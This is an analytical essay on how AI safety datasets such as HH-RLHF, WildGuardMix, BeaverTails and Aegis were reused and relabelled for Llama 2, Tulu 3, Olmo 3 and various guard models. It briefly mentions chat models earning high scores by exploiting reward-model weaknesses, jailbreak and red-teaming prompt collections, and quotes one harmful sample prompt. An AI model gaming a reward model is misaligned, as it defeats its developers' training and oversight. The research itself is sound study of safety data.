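Meta used nearly all of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, to build Llama 2, the open-weight chat model it released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta kept each of Anthropic's preference pairs intact, with the prompt, both responses and the recorded choice. It used 43,966 harmlessness pairs and 122,387 helpfulness pairs, which together equal about 98% of the number in the public release.

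Meta first used public datasets because its own annotators were still collecting comparisons. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), it eventually had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and 1.5 million public ones. HH-RLHF made up about 6% of the combined total but had a larger role in the safety reward model. Meta trained that model on all its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, plus about 10% helpfulness data.

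The Anthropic pairs weren't ideal for training Llama 2's reward models, which have to judge Llama 2's responses, because the pairs contain responses from other models. Meta kept the public data because it saw no sign that the data made the reward models worse. Its researchers also hoped that more varied data would make it harder for the chat model to earn high scores by exploiting a reward model's weaknesses.

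The safety reward model picked the preferred response 74.7% of the time on Anthropic's harmlessness test and 64.5% of the time on Meta's own safety test, where many pairs were nearly tied. Its accuracy was 94.3% when Meta's annotators had rated one response significantly better and 55.3% when they saw almost no difference.

The score on Anthropic's test is surprisingly high, given that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of items, so they are only roughly comparable. But the reward model may have learned patterns in these workers' choices, including some that had little to do with harm.

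Anthropic's pairs influenced the chat model indirectly, through the reward models that scored Llama 2's responses. Meta based the reward on the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. The chat model therefore didn't imitate Anthropic's "chosen" responses at this stage, many of which Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful. The effects still spread to the smaller Llama 2 models, because Meta fine-tuned them on responses that the largest model had written and a reward model had selected.

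Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Kunlun, used WildGuardMix to train their Skywork reward models. Their training set has 81,973 preference pairs from seven public datasets, including 6,709 (about 8%) from WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix has no preference pairs, but many of its prompts have both compliant responses and refusals, which they paired. For prompts labelled harmful, they marked the refusal as chosen and the compliant response as rejected, and they did the opposite for prompts labelled harmless.

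Suppose WildGuardMix contained the question about reading a sister's diary, labelled "harmful". The response that declines would be chosen, and the one that advises putting the diary back at the same angle would be rejected. If GPT-4 had labelled the question "harmless", the two responses would switch, and training would teach the reward model to favour the one that gives the advice. A single wrong label on a prompt therefore reverses every pair made from it.

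An early version of the reward model, trained on the other datasets, already ranked most of the pairs with plain prompts correctly, so Liu and colleagues left those pairs out and concentrated on adversarial prompts. This saves training effort, but the adversarial prompts may also have been the hardest for GPT-4 to label.

Some information about the labels was also lost when the datasets were reused. In their table of sources for Skywork, Liu and colleagues list the annotator for WildGuardMix as "Human". That is correct for the test split, but they used only the training set, whose labels come mostly from GPT-4. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which uses both splits to test a method for detecting harmful prompts, describes the difference correctly.

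In October 2024 the two Skywork models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Liu and colleagues released their pairs and cite four later papers that used them. Models trained on those pairs learn from WildGuardMix labels, even if their developers list only Skywork's data.

### Chat models

Reuse is hardest to trace in Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models from 2024. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes safety training on in-house data and on modified public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The abbreviated references for the public datasets match the papers on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes a repeated cycle in which the team assembled data, trained with DPO, tested the model, had a red team attack it and then assembled more data to fix the weaknesses.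 The share of public data presumably fell as the team added its own.

This account leaves unclear whether Microsoft kept the original prompts, responses or labels. The distinction also matters legally for BeaverTails, because its non-commercial terms don't apply to the original questions. Microsoft used the same datasets for phi-3-mini, phi-3-small, phi-3-medium and phi-3.5-MoE, with slightly more examples for the last three.

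The Allen Institute for AI publishes much more detail about its models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 50,000 WildGuardMix prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 26,356 for DPO. The Tulu team kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from GPT-4o, because weaker models had written the originals. For DPO, the team generated responses with Tulu 3 and other models and obtained new preferences between them. Skywork had kept the original responses, which makes sense because a reward model is trained on both good and bad responses.

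Before training, the Tulu team searched WildGuardMix for runs of eight tokens shared with its safety tests and removed the 1.1% of the dataset that overlapped. This method catches copied passages, but it can miss new prompts that the same generator produced on the same theme.

Tulu 3 probably also includes some prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They make up about 11% of the WildGuardMix training set, so if the 50,000 WildGuardMix prompts in Tulu 3 were a representative sample, about 5,500 of them came from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Tulu 3's list of prompt sources doesn't include HH-RLHF, so a count based on that list would miss them.

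Olmo 3, released by the same institute in late 2025, reuses many of these prompts. It comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) confirms that, for the Think version, the team kept Tulu 3's safety prompts and generated new reasoning and answers with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The 7-billion-parameter Think model trained on 38,315 WildGuardMix prompts, and the 32-billion-parameter model on 36,673.

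The Instruct version used 49,373 WildGuardMix prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The team replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in the fine-tuning data with answers from GPT-4.1, but probably kept the GPT-4o answers that Tulu 3 had used for the WildGuardMix prompts. It used another 12,037 WildGuardMix prompts for DPO. In many of the DPO pairs, the team marked a response from Qwen3 32B as chosen and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected, without using WildGuardMix's safety labels.

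Olmo 3 Instruct may be trained on the same prompt several times. The team started its training from the Think model, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If both versions took their WildGuardMix prompts from Tulu 3's 50,000, at least 37,000 prompts must appear in the supervised fine-tuning data for both 7-billion-parameter models. The team then drew the DPO prompts from the Instruct set. Some WildGuardMix prompts may also appear before fine-tuning, because the team included a sample of Tulu 3's fine-tuning data in a late phase of pretraining.

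The same prompts can still lead to different behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 65.8 out of 100 on Olmo 3's safety tests and the Instruct model scored 89.5. The answers from DeepSeek R1 may be part of the reason, since a small Qwen model trained to imitate R1 scored only 54.0. But the two Olmo models also differ in their other training data and in whether they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety answers.

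The test scores also depend on WildGuardMix. The Olmo team used the WildGuard classifier, which was trained on that dataset, to judge responses in its safety tests. Labels that the team didn't need for training Olmo therefore still influence the scores.

| Models | Public source | Amount used | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reward models | HH-RLHF | 166,353 pairs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
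| Skywork reward models | WildGuardMix | 6,709 pairs | Kept | Kept | Turned into preferences |
| Phi-3 | Probably HH-RLHF and BeaverTails | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tulu 3 | WildGuardMix | 50,000 prompts for fine-tuning; 26,356 for DPO | Kept | Replaced | New preferences for DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | WildGuardMix | 38,315 prompts for fine-tuning | Kept | Replaced | None needed for fine-tuning |
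| Olmo 3 Instruct | WildGuardMix | 49,373 prompts for fine-tuning; 12,037 for DPO | Kept | Replaced | New preferences for DPO |

Replacing a dataset's responses and preferences removes many of the old errors, but the prompts still cover the same topics and disguise requests in the same ways.

### The share of safety data

WildGuardMix is a small part of the total training data in these chat models. It supplied about 5% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning in Tulu 3 and about 2% in both versions of Olmo 3. Most of the rest is for mathematics, programming and general conversation. The picture changes when one counts only the prompts that the developers classify as safety data:

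| Training stage | Safety prompts | From WildGuardMix | From WildGuardMix or WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, fine-tuning | 110,983 | 45% | 90% |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 63,695 | 41% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, fine-tuning | 89,642 | 43% | 89% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | 110,295 | 45% | 90% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 45% | 92% |

The remaining safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or question, such as those based on a false assumption. It also has similar requests that a model should answer, which helps prevent over-refusal.

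Safety data is a small part of Tulu 3's training data, but when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model without it, the model's average on the safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. The team removed all three safety collections together, so the contribution of WildGuardMix alone is unknown. But if the safety prompts leave out a topic, few other examples in the mixture seem able to make up for it.

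WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a large public log of chatbot conversations, according to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful intent inside a model. WildChat is also the largest source of ordinary chat prompts in Olmo 3.

The study trained its detector on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak. After a reviewer raised the overlap between the two datasets, the researchers selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used tactics absent from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these. The datasets are therefore related but far from identical, and training on both probably adds some variety.

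Licences help explain why BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are missing from Olmo 3. The Olmo team filtered out examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, which would exclude both. Non-commercial licences are unusual for safety data. Röttger and colleagues found Creative Commons versions of them on only 15 of their 144 datasets.

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the institute that helped create WildGuardMix, and its staff naturally know and trust their own data. Their use of it is therefore better evidence of one group's habits than of practice across open models. Meta and Kunlun had no such tie to the datasets they reused, but two companies are too few to estimate how common reuse by outside developers is.

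### Models with undisclosed data

Many developers don't publish enough about their safety data for anyone to measure reuse. Röttger and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 releases with safety results used undisclosed proprietary data in their safety testing. Companies have at least as much reason to keep their training data private, since publishing it can reveal how they built a model and expose them to licence disputes.

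Downloading a model doesn't reveal which examples it was trained on, because the weights contain no list of them. Researchers can sometimes detect training text by checking whether a model assigns it unusually high probability. This could work if the developer trained on a dataset's original responses. It is less promising if the developer kept only the prompts, as with Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, because supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the response and not the prompt.

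The documented models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none is among the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. They show that developers of widely used models have reused these datasets, but not how much this reuse continues in the newest models.

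## Use in guard models and in later datasets

Guard models are somewhat easier to trace than chat models, because more of their developers name the training data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on the reasoning that chat models write before they answer, and listed each guard's base model, year and training data. Several of the 18 are different sizes of one model with the same training data, so it makes more sense to count families:

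| Family | Models tested | Training data listed | Link to the four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 5 | HH-RLHF and in-house data (versions 1 to 3); in-house data (version 4) | Yes, versions 1 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data | Yes |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 1 | WildGuardMix training set | Yes |
| PolyGuard (Carnegie Mellon and others) | 2 | PolyGuardMix | Yes, through WildGuardMix |
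| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 1 | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 | Probably |
| Octopus (Alibaba) | 1 | S-Eval | None listed |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | 2 | XGuard-Train-Open-200K and in-house data | Unknown |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 3 | In-house data | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 1 | In-house data | Unknown |

Four of the nine families use at least one of the four datasets, directly or through a derived dataset. Nemotron Safety Guard may be a fifth, because its training set, judging by its name, is the successor to Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia dataset that contains HH-RLHF prompts.

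Wu and colleagues chose these guards for a benchmark rather than because of their training data, so the count is a better guide to how common reuse is than a list of known users. The count may still be too low, because "in-house data" can include public prompts that a company has relabelled.

Reuse also affects the TRACE benchmark. Wu and colleagues took its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, which is also Octopus's training data, and its safe prompts from WildChat, which is part of PolyGuard's training data, PolyGuardMix. TRACE therefore isn't fully held out for either guard.

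### Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

The phrase "HH-RLHF and in-house data" covers two very different training sets. For the first Llama Guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) kept only the crowdworker's opening message from each conversation in Anthropic's harmlessness data. They used one of Meta's Llama models to generate new responses, some helpful and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled both the prompts and the responses.

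Meta's team judged 52% of these prompts safe. The prompts come from conversations in which workers were trying to provoke a chatbot, but such an attack can start with an innocent question.

The TRACE table lists 13,997 training examples for Llama Guard 1, but that is the size of the whole dataset. Inan and colleagues held back a quarter for evaluation, which leaves about 10,500 for training. It is also not entirely clear which Anthropic collection they used. They describe it as preference data about harmlessness, which fits HH-RLHF, but cite Ganguli and colleagues' paper on the red-teaming collection. The two collections probably share many conversations, so the distinction matters little here.

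Wu and colleagues list the same two data sources for Llama Guard 2 and 3 but don't give their sizes, so the share of these versions' training data that came from Anthropic is unknown.

Google relied much less on Anthropic's data. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a pool of 120,000 examples written by language models, to which the team added 14,000 from HH-RLHF for variety, or about 10% of the total. The team kept only the opening message from half of the HH-RLHF examples, and the opening message and first response from the other half.

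A selection program then cut the pool to 15,000. It grouped similar texts and mostly picked those that an earlier Google model had given a roughly 50% chance of being a violation, since a guard model learns little from clear cases. Three raters labelled each example, and the team kept the majority label. The team used 10,500 examples for training and the rest for testing. It then made extra training examples by swapping identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and keeping the label.

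If the program had picked at random, about 1,100 of the 10,500 would have come from HH-RLHF. The actual number could be much higher or lower, depending on how uncertain the earlier model was about Anthropic's conversations.

### From HH-RLHF to Aegis and WildGuardMix

Nvidia's Aegis dataset also starts from prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had a Mistral model write new responses to these prompts. Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three labels for each.

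One published example begins with the question "How can I ship a bomb to my friend without getting caught?" The Aegis annotators assigned the conversation to two categories, illegal weapons and criminal planning.

About 13% of the examples are labeled "Needs Caution", which is for ambiguous cases. Ghosh and colleagues trained one guard to treat these as unsafe and another to treat them as safe. Both guards started from Llama Guard, which Meta had already trained on Anthropic's prompts with its own labels. The guards were therefore trained on Anthropic's prompts twice, perhaps on some of the same ones, under two sets of rules.

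Rao and colleagues reused 3,099 prompts from Nvidia's Aegis dataset in WildGuardMix, and GPT-4 judged 1,997 of them harmful. These make up 94% of the harmful prompts written by crowdworkers in WildGuardMix.

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of Aegis, which has 34,248 examples with prompts from HH-RLHF and three other public collections. A Mistral model generated most of the responses, and Google's Gemma 2 added 5,200 refusals. The researchers wanted a dataset that companies could use commercially, so they rejected BeaverTails because its answers came from Alpaca, a model trained on OpenAI output, and WildGuardMix because GPT-4 had generated most of it.

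The annotators had judged each conversation as a whole, so the researchers had to derive separate labels for prompts and responses. A prompt takes the label of its conversation. A harmless question can therefore count as unsafe because of Mistral's answer. Ghosh and colleagues defend this by arguing that a prompt that draws out harm should count as unsafe. A response in a safe conversation counts as safe. If the conversation is unsafe, three language models vote on the response, because it may be a refusal.

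Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their instructions by testing which combination produced labels that best matched WildGuard's. They could not use WildGuard's labels directly because of its licence.

Prompts from the first Aegis dataset helped train WildGuard, and WildGuard's classifications then helped determine how the second Aegis labels responses. The three models that label those responses each make their own classifications, but they were chosen for agreeing with WildGuard. If WildGuard regularly misclassifies a certain kind of response, they are more likely to misclassify it too.

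### PolyGuardMix

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) created PolyGuardMix, a dataset of 1.91 million examples for training guard models in 17 languages. Of these, 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix. That equals WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items multiplied by 17, so about three-quarters of PolyGuardMix consists of the same items in different languages.

The other 430,000 examples come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the two public chat logs that are also sources for WildGuardMix. They add real conversations in many languages, which WildGuardMix lacks.

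Anthropic's prompts are in PolyGuardMix as well. The 9,491 in WildGuardMix become about 161,000 across the 17 languages.

Two open translation models translated the prompts and responses. Kumar and colleagues relabeled the English text, using Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o as judges. Where the two disagreed, the old WildGuardMix labels and a larger Llama model helped decide the label. The researchers then copied the final labels to the other 16 languages, so any remaining mistake appears in all 17.

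The judges are also connected to the earlier data. Llama Guard 3 was trained partly on HH-RLHF, according to Wu and colleagues, and GPT-4o is a successor to GPT-4, which labelled WildGuardMix. The new labels may therefore repeat some of the old mistakes, though using two judges from different companies should catch others.

Annotators checked 50 examples in each of the 16 languages. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 between the verdicts on the English text and those on its translation, so copying labels between languages seems reasonable. Alpha between annotators was only 0.46, which suggests that many of the labels are debatable in any language.

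The accompanying test set, PolyGuardPrompts, is a translation of the WildGuardMix test split, so a guard model trained on WildGuardMix has been trained on similar examples, at least in English.

### Guards that keep the original labels

Meta and Google replaced the original labels when they built their guard models, but the developers of several later guard models kept them. The simplest case of keeping the labels is BeaverDam, which Ji and colleagues trained on the original BeaverTails questions, answers and labels.

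The games company Roblox did this on a larger scale. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on 384,233 examples. BeaverTails supplied 99,481 of them, WildGuardMix 86,717 and Aegis 24,204. These three public datasets make up 55% of the training set, and the rest is synthetic.

Nandwana and colleagues kept each dataset's own categories and treated every category as a separate task, so they did not have to map the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails onto another scheme. This also lets the guard model learn that a text, such as an answer that encourages people to join a demonstration, can be unsafe under one policy and safe under another. The method does not correct labels that are wrong under their own dataset's rules.

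Nandwana and colleagues call the three datasets "public-domain", although BeaverTails has a non-commercial licence. They also count SafeRLHF among the tests on unfamiliar material, but Rao and colleagues had reported that SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails.

The Roblox team criticised the common practice of taking prompts from collections such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF for limiting variety. For the synthetic part of the training set, a language model wrote new prompts from Roblox's own safety policy. The public part still contains many of the old prompts because it includes BeaverTails and Aegis, which both took prompts from Anthropic.

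Some researchers add explanations to the old labels. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. To create training examples, the researchers gave DeepSeek R1 a conversation from WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0 and its recorded label, and had it write the reasoning. If the label is wrong, the guard model learns from an argument for the wrong answer, which could make the mistake harder to spot.

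The study presents the two datasets as complementary, so that its conclusions don't depend on the biases of a single dataset. They aren't fully independent, because WildGuardMix contains 3,099 prompts from the first Aegis dataset, which Aegis 2.0 extends. Even if Aegis 2.0 still includes all 3,099, they make up only about 4% of WildGuardMix's training set and 10% of Aegis 2.0's, so the argument mostly holds.

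Small choices can also change the labels a guard learns from. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes training on Aegis 2.0 prompts, using each prompt's majority label and counting ties as unsafe. For BeaverTails, the researchers used the smaller release, which has only one label per answer.

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained a family of small, fast guard models partly on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. They added synthetic prompts for a 996-category scheme, and translations for versions that cover 23 languages.

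Stepanov and Smechov also name WildGuardMix as a training source for AprielGuard, a guard model from the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow's own paper, *AprielGuard* (2025), doesn't support this. Its summary mentions a mix of open and synthetic data, but its data section describes the training set of about 328,000 examples as "entirely synthetic", with text from Mixtral and in-house models. The data section is more specific and probably right, so AprielGuard is not good evidence of reuse.

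### The family tree

The table shows which parts of each source survived at each step.

| From | To | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming collection | BeaverTails | Kept, some with added context | Replaced (Alpaca) | Replaced (contracted annotators) |
| HH-RLHF | Llama Guard 1 | Kept | Replaced (Llama) | Replaced (Meta's red team) |
| HH-RLHF | ShieldGemma | Kept | Kept for half, dropped for half | Replaced (three raters) |
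| HH-RLHF | Aegis | Kept | Replaced (Mistral) | Replaced (12 annotators) |
| HH-RLHF | Aegis 2.0 | Kept | Replaced (Mistral, Gemma 2) | Replaced (annotators and three models) |
| Aegis | WildGuardMix | Kept | Dropped | Replaced (GPT-4) |
| WildGuardMix | PolyGuardMix | Translated | Translated | Redone, with the old labels used in disputes |
| BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Aegis | Roblox Guard 1.0 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
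| WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 | *Safety Through Reasoning* guards | Kept | Kept | Kept, with reasoning added |

The longest chain of reuse runs from HH-RLHF through Aegis and WildGuardMix to PolyGuardMix. If the question about shipping a bomb is in all four datasets, it has four sets of labels: a crowdworker's choice between two replies, categories from Nvidia's annotators, a label from GPT-4 and another from the PolyGuard judges.

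None of these guards was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, mostly because preference pairs are the wrong format for training a guard. The doubtful choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore affected reward models, such as those for Llama 2, much more directly than they affected guards. The labels in BeaverTails and WildGuardMix are already in the right format, and guards such as Roblox Guard were trained on them unchanged, including any errors.

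The reused prompts include few examples of some harms. In Llama Guard's data, only 89 of the 13,997 prompts (0.6%) concern suicide or self-harm. Aegis, which took its prompts from the same Anthropic data, has 190 such examples (0.7%). Criminal planning is the largest harm category in both. The two companies used different annotators and definitions, so the similar proportions probably reflect what Anthropic's crowdworkers chose to write about.

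### Repetition across datasets

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped the sources of 83 widely used datasets for training language models after pretraining. They chose these by downloads, likes and citations in the general, mathematics, code and science domains. Safety was not one of the domains, so the results show how borrowing between datasets can lead to repetition, but not how common repetition is in safety data.

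The researchers had AI agents do the tracing. For each dataset, the agents:

1. checked that it existed on Hugging Face and found its release date;
2. collected its description, code pages, blog posts and papers;
3. looked for datasets that its creators had actually built on, ignoring those they had only mentioned or used for testing;
4. recorded each source with the type of reuse, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence.

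Another agent merged the records, matched different names for the same dataset and removed impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset built from it. People reviewed the uncertain cases. The agents then repeated the process for every source they had found, and stopped at datasets that had no known source or dated from before 2020.

A map built outward from 83 datasets reached 430 datasets, with 971 links between them. Mathematics had the longest chains, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general data. The chain from HH-RLHF to PolyGuardMix has three links, which would be about average for mathematics.

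Long chains can bring the same examples into a dataset by more than one route. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, combines one mathematics dataset with a larger one that already contained it. Li and colleagues counted an example as redundant only if its instruction, input and output all matched another example exactly. By this measure, most of the 83 datasets had very little redundancy, but 17 had more than 1%. Fast-Math-R1-SFT had 5.3%, and open-instruct-v1 had the most, at 46.5%.

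Exact matching would miss much of the reuse in safety data. All of Llama Guard 1's prompts came from Anthropic, but Meta replaced the responses, so no full example would match HH-RLHF. Exact matching would also miss the 16 translations of each WildGuardMix item in PolyGuardMix.

A looser test finds far more repetition. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for specialised fields, describes combining 42,537 prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF with 30,007 from Aegis 2.0. The researchers represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and removed prompts whose lists were very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.9). This left 6,427 prompts from HH-RLHF and 21,734 from Aegis 2.0, together 39% of the original total.

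Only 15% of the HH-RLHF prompts remained. Much of the loss probably comes from repetition within HH-RLHF, where one conversation produces about four comparisons with the same opening message. Removing these repeats alone would reduce 42,537 prompts to roughly 10,600. Reused templates and the HH-RLHF prompts already in Aegis 2.0 could explain the rest. A developer who added the sizes of the two datasets would greatly overestimate the variety of the prompts.

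Li and colleagues found that test questions can spread through the same chains of dataset reuse. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 38% of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark because two of its sources had included them, although its creators did not add the benchmark themselves. In safety, the nearest equivalent is a test built from some of the same earlier datasets as the training data. For this reason, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* recommends that researchers leave out prompts close to those in WildGuardMix when they report results on WildJailbreak.

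A map like this is limited by the documents it is built from. Li and colleagues point out that their agents cannot find a source that a dataset's creators didn't report, and that the language models behind the agents can produce false links. Published descriptions can also be wrong, as the conflicting accounts of AprielGuard show.

Li and colleagues also used their map to build a more varied dataset. They took instructions only from datasets at the start of the chains and removed near-duplicates, which left 570,000 instructions. This set scored 452 on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains, compared with 376 for Tulu 3's 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Tracing the guard datasets back in the same way would lead mainly to Anthropic's crowdworkers, prompts written by GPT-4 and public chat logs.

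## What shared data does for cost and reproducibility

Developers keep reusing these few sources partly because new labels are expensive, and reuse saves a lot of money. Sharing a dataset also makes results easier to check and compare, but less than it seems to, because papers that name the same dataset often use different parts of it or change its labels.

### The price of labels

One published price comes from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that people rated for toxicity and six related qualities. According to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, the Google unit Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents for each judgement. Ten annotators rating every comment on all seven qualities would therefore cost about two million dollars:

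$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 7 \times 10 \times \$0.015 = \$2.1\text{ million}$$

Relabelling HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs with three annotators per pair would take 482,400 judgements. This would probably cost more than $7,236, the total at the 1.5 cents per judgement that Jigsaw paid for a single verdict on a short comment. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 1.5 cents buys 3.6 seconds of work, which is too short for an HH-RLHF annotator to read a conversation and two possible replies.

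| Assumed price per judgement | Cost of 482,400 judgements |
|---|---|
| 1.5 cents (one Civil Comments judgement) | $7,236 |
| 10.5 cents (all seven judgements on one comment) | $50,652 |
| 50 cents (two minutes at $15 an hour) | $241,200 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, although both the wage and the two minutes are assumptions. It leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and checking annotators, and of redoing batches that fail inspection, as many did for BeaverTails. A new dataset would cost even more, because someone would also have to write the prompts.

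Computing costs far less than labelling. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, and each model took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). At an assumed $3 an hour, each model would cost $12 to train. Collecting three judgements on each pair, at 50 cents a judgement, would have cost $15,000.

Free labels therefore let very small teams run experiments. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared four training methods on eight base models using a single GPU. They published their code and data, so another small team could build on their work.

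The cost argument for reusing public datasets has weakened somewhat since Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, because language models can now do much of the labelling, as GPT-4 did for WildGuardMix. However, datasets labelled by the same model may share its mistakes.

Fixed responses also save computing. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with an online version, in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model picks the better ones. They estimated that ordinary DPO needs twice as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, and the online version 688 times as much.

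The second estimate is probably far too high. It assumes that the model reprocesses the whole text each time it adds a token, whereas standard software stores the earlier calculations. Without that repetition, the same arithmetic gives about eight times the computing of supervised fine-tuning. Online training takes more computing than training on a fixed dataset, but it produced a safer model. Averaged over three sets of test prompts and two guard models used as judges, 17.1% of the responses from Llama 2 7B were unsafe after online training, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO.

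### Rerunning a recipe and comparing methods

A fixed dataset lets another group rerun a published training recipe. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with the original DPO procedure on HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses for one pass through the data, then ran DPO for two passes. They also tried other batch sizes and learning rates but found that the original settings worked best. Those settings were 64 pairs per update, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

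That is useful confirmation that the settings work for someone other than the inventors of DPO. A full reproduction would repeat a published experiment and check whether the results match, but Chehbouni and colleagues kept the recipe and changed the data to find out what models learn from HH-RLHF. They trained on the full dataset, on the helpfulness half alone, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They chose older base models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, to be sure that any safety behaviour came from HH-RLHF.

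Researchers more often keep the data the same and change the method. Cherednichenko and Klypa did this with PKU-SafeRLHF to test Suan, their alternative to DPO. Suan has an explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model, which should help it avoid over-refusal and poor answers. They compared it with DPO and two variants: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and SafeDPO, which also uses safety labels. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

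| Training | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Answer quality on Arena-Hard (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.1% | 4.14 |
| DPO | 3.2% | 3.77 |
| IPO | 9.9% | 3.87 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 2.50 |
| Suan | 8.2% | 4.21 |

The base model and source data are the same in every row, so neither can explain why SafeDPO gave much worse answers than Suan. If each method's inventors had used their own private dataset, nobody could tell whether the method or the data caused the difference.

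Shared data doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, though. Cherednichenko and Klypa used published default settings for the other methods but tuned Suan, and they chose one of its settings using three of the tests they later reported results on. They partly addressed this problem by trying several values of $\beta$ for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama 3.1. At every value they tried, Suan gave more helpful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than the other two.

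Guard models offer a similar case. GuardReasoner, an earlier guard, writes out its reasoning before each verdict. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) wanted to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out, so they trained a guard, CoLaGuard, that does the intermediate steps in its internal states. They trained it on the 127,000 examples compiled for GuardReasoner from the WildGuard training data, Aegis, BeaverTails and the ToxicChat dataset.

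At 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner had almost the same average F1 on harmful prompts (84.2 and 84.4), but CoLaGuard was about 13 times faster. Both were trained on the same examples, so the difference in speed must come from the method. Their training wasn't identical, though, because Sai and colleagues left out the refusal task and gave CoLaGuard several extra passes through the data.

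Sai and colleagues also report that CoLaGuard beat Meta's Llama Guard 3 by 8.2 points in average F1 across ten tests. That result is much weaker evidence about the method, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on different data and five of the ten tests come from datasets that also supplied CoLaGuard's training examples.

Public data also lets readers look up the examples behind a surprising result. Anyone who doubts the SafeDPO score can download the pairs and check whether the safe responses are mostly short refusals, which might teach a model to give unhelpful answers. Outsiders can't do this with the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, because Meta kept them private.

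### Different data under the same name

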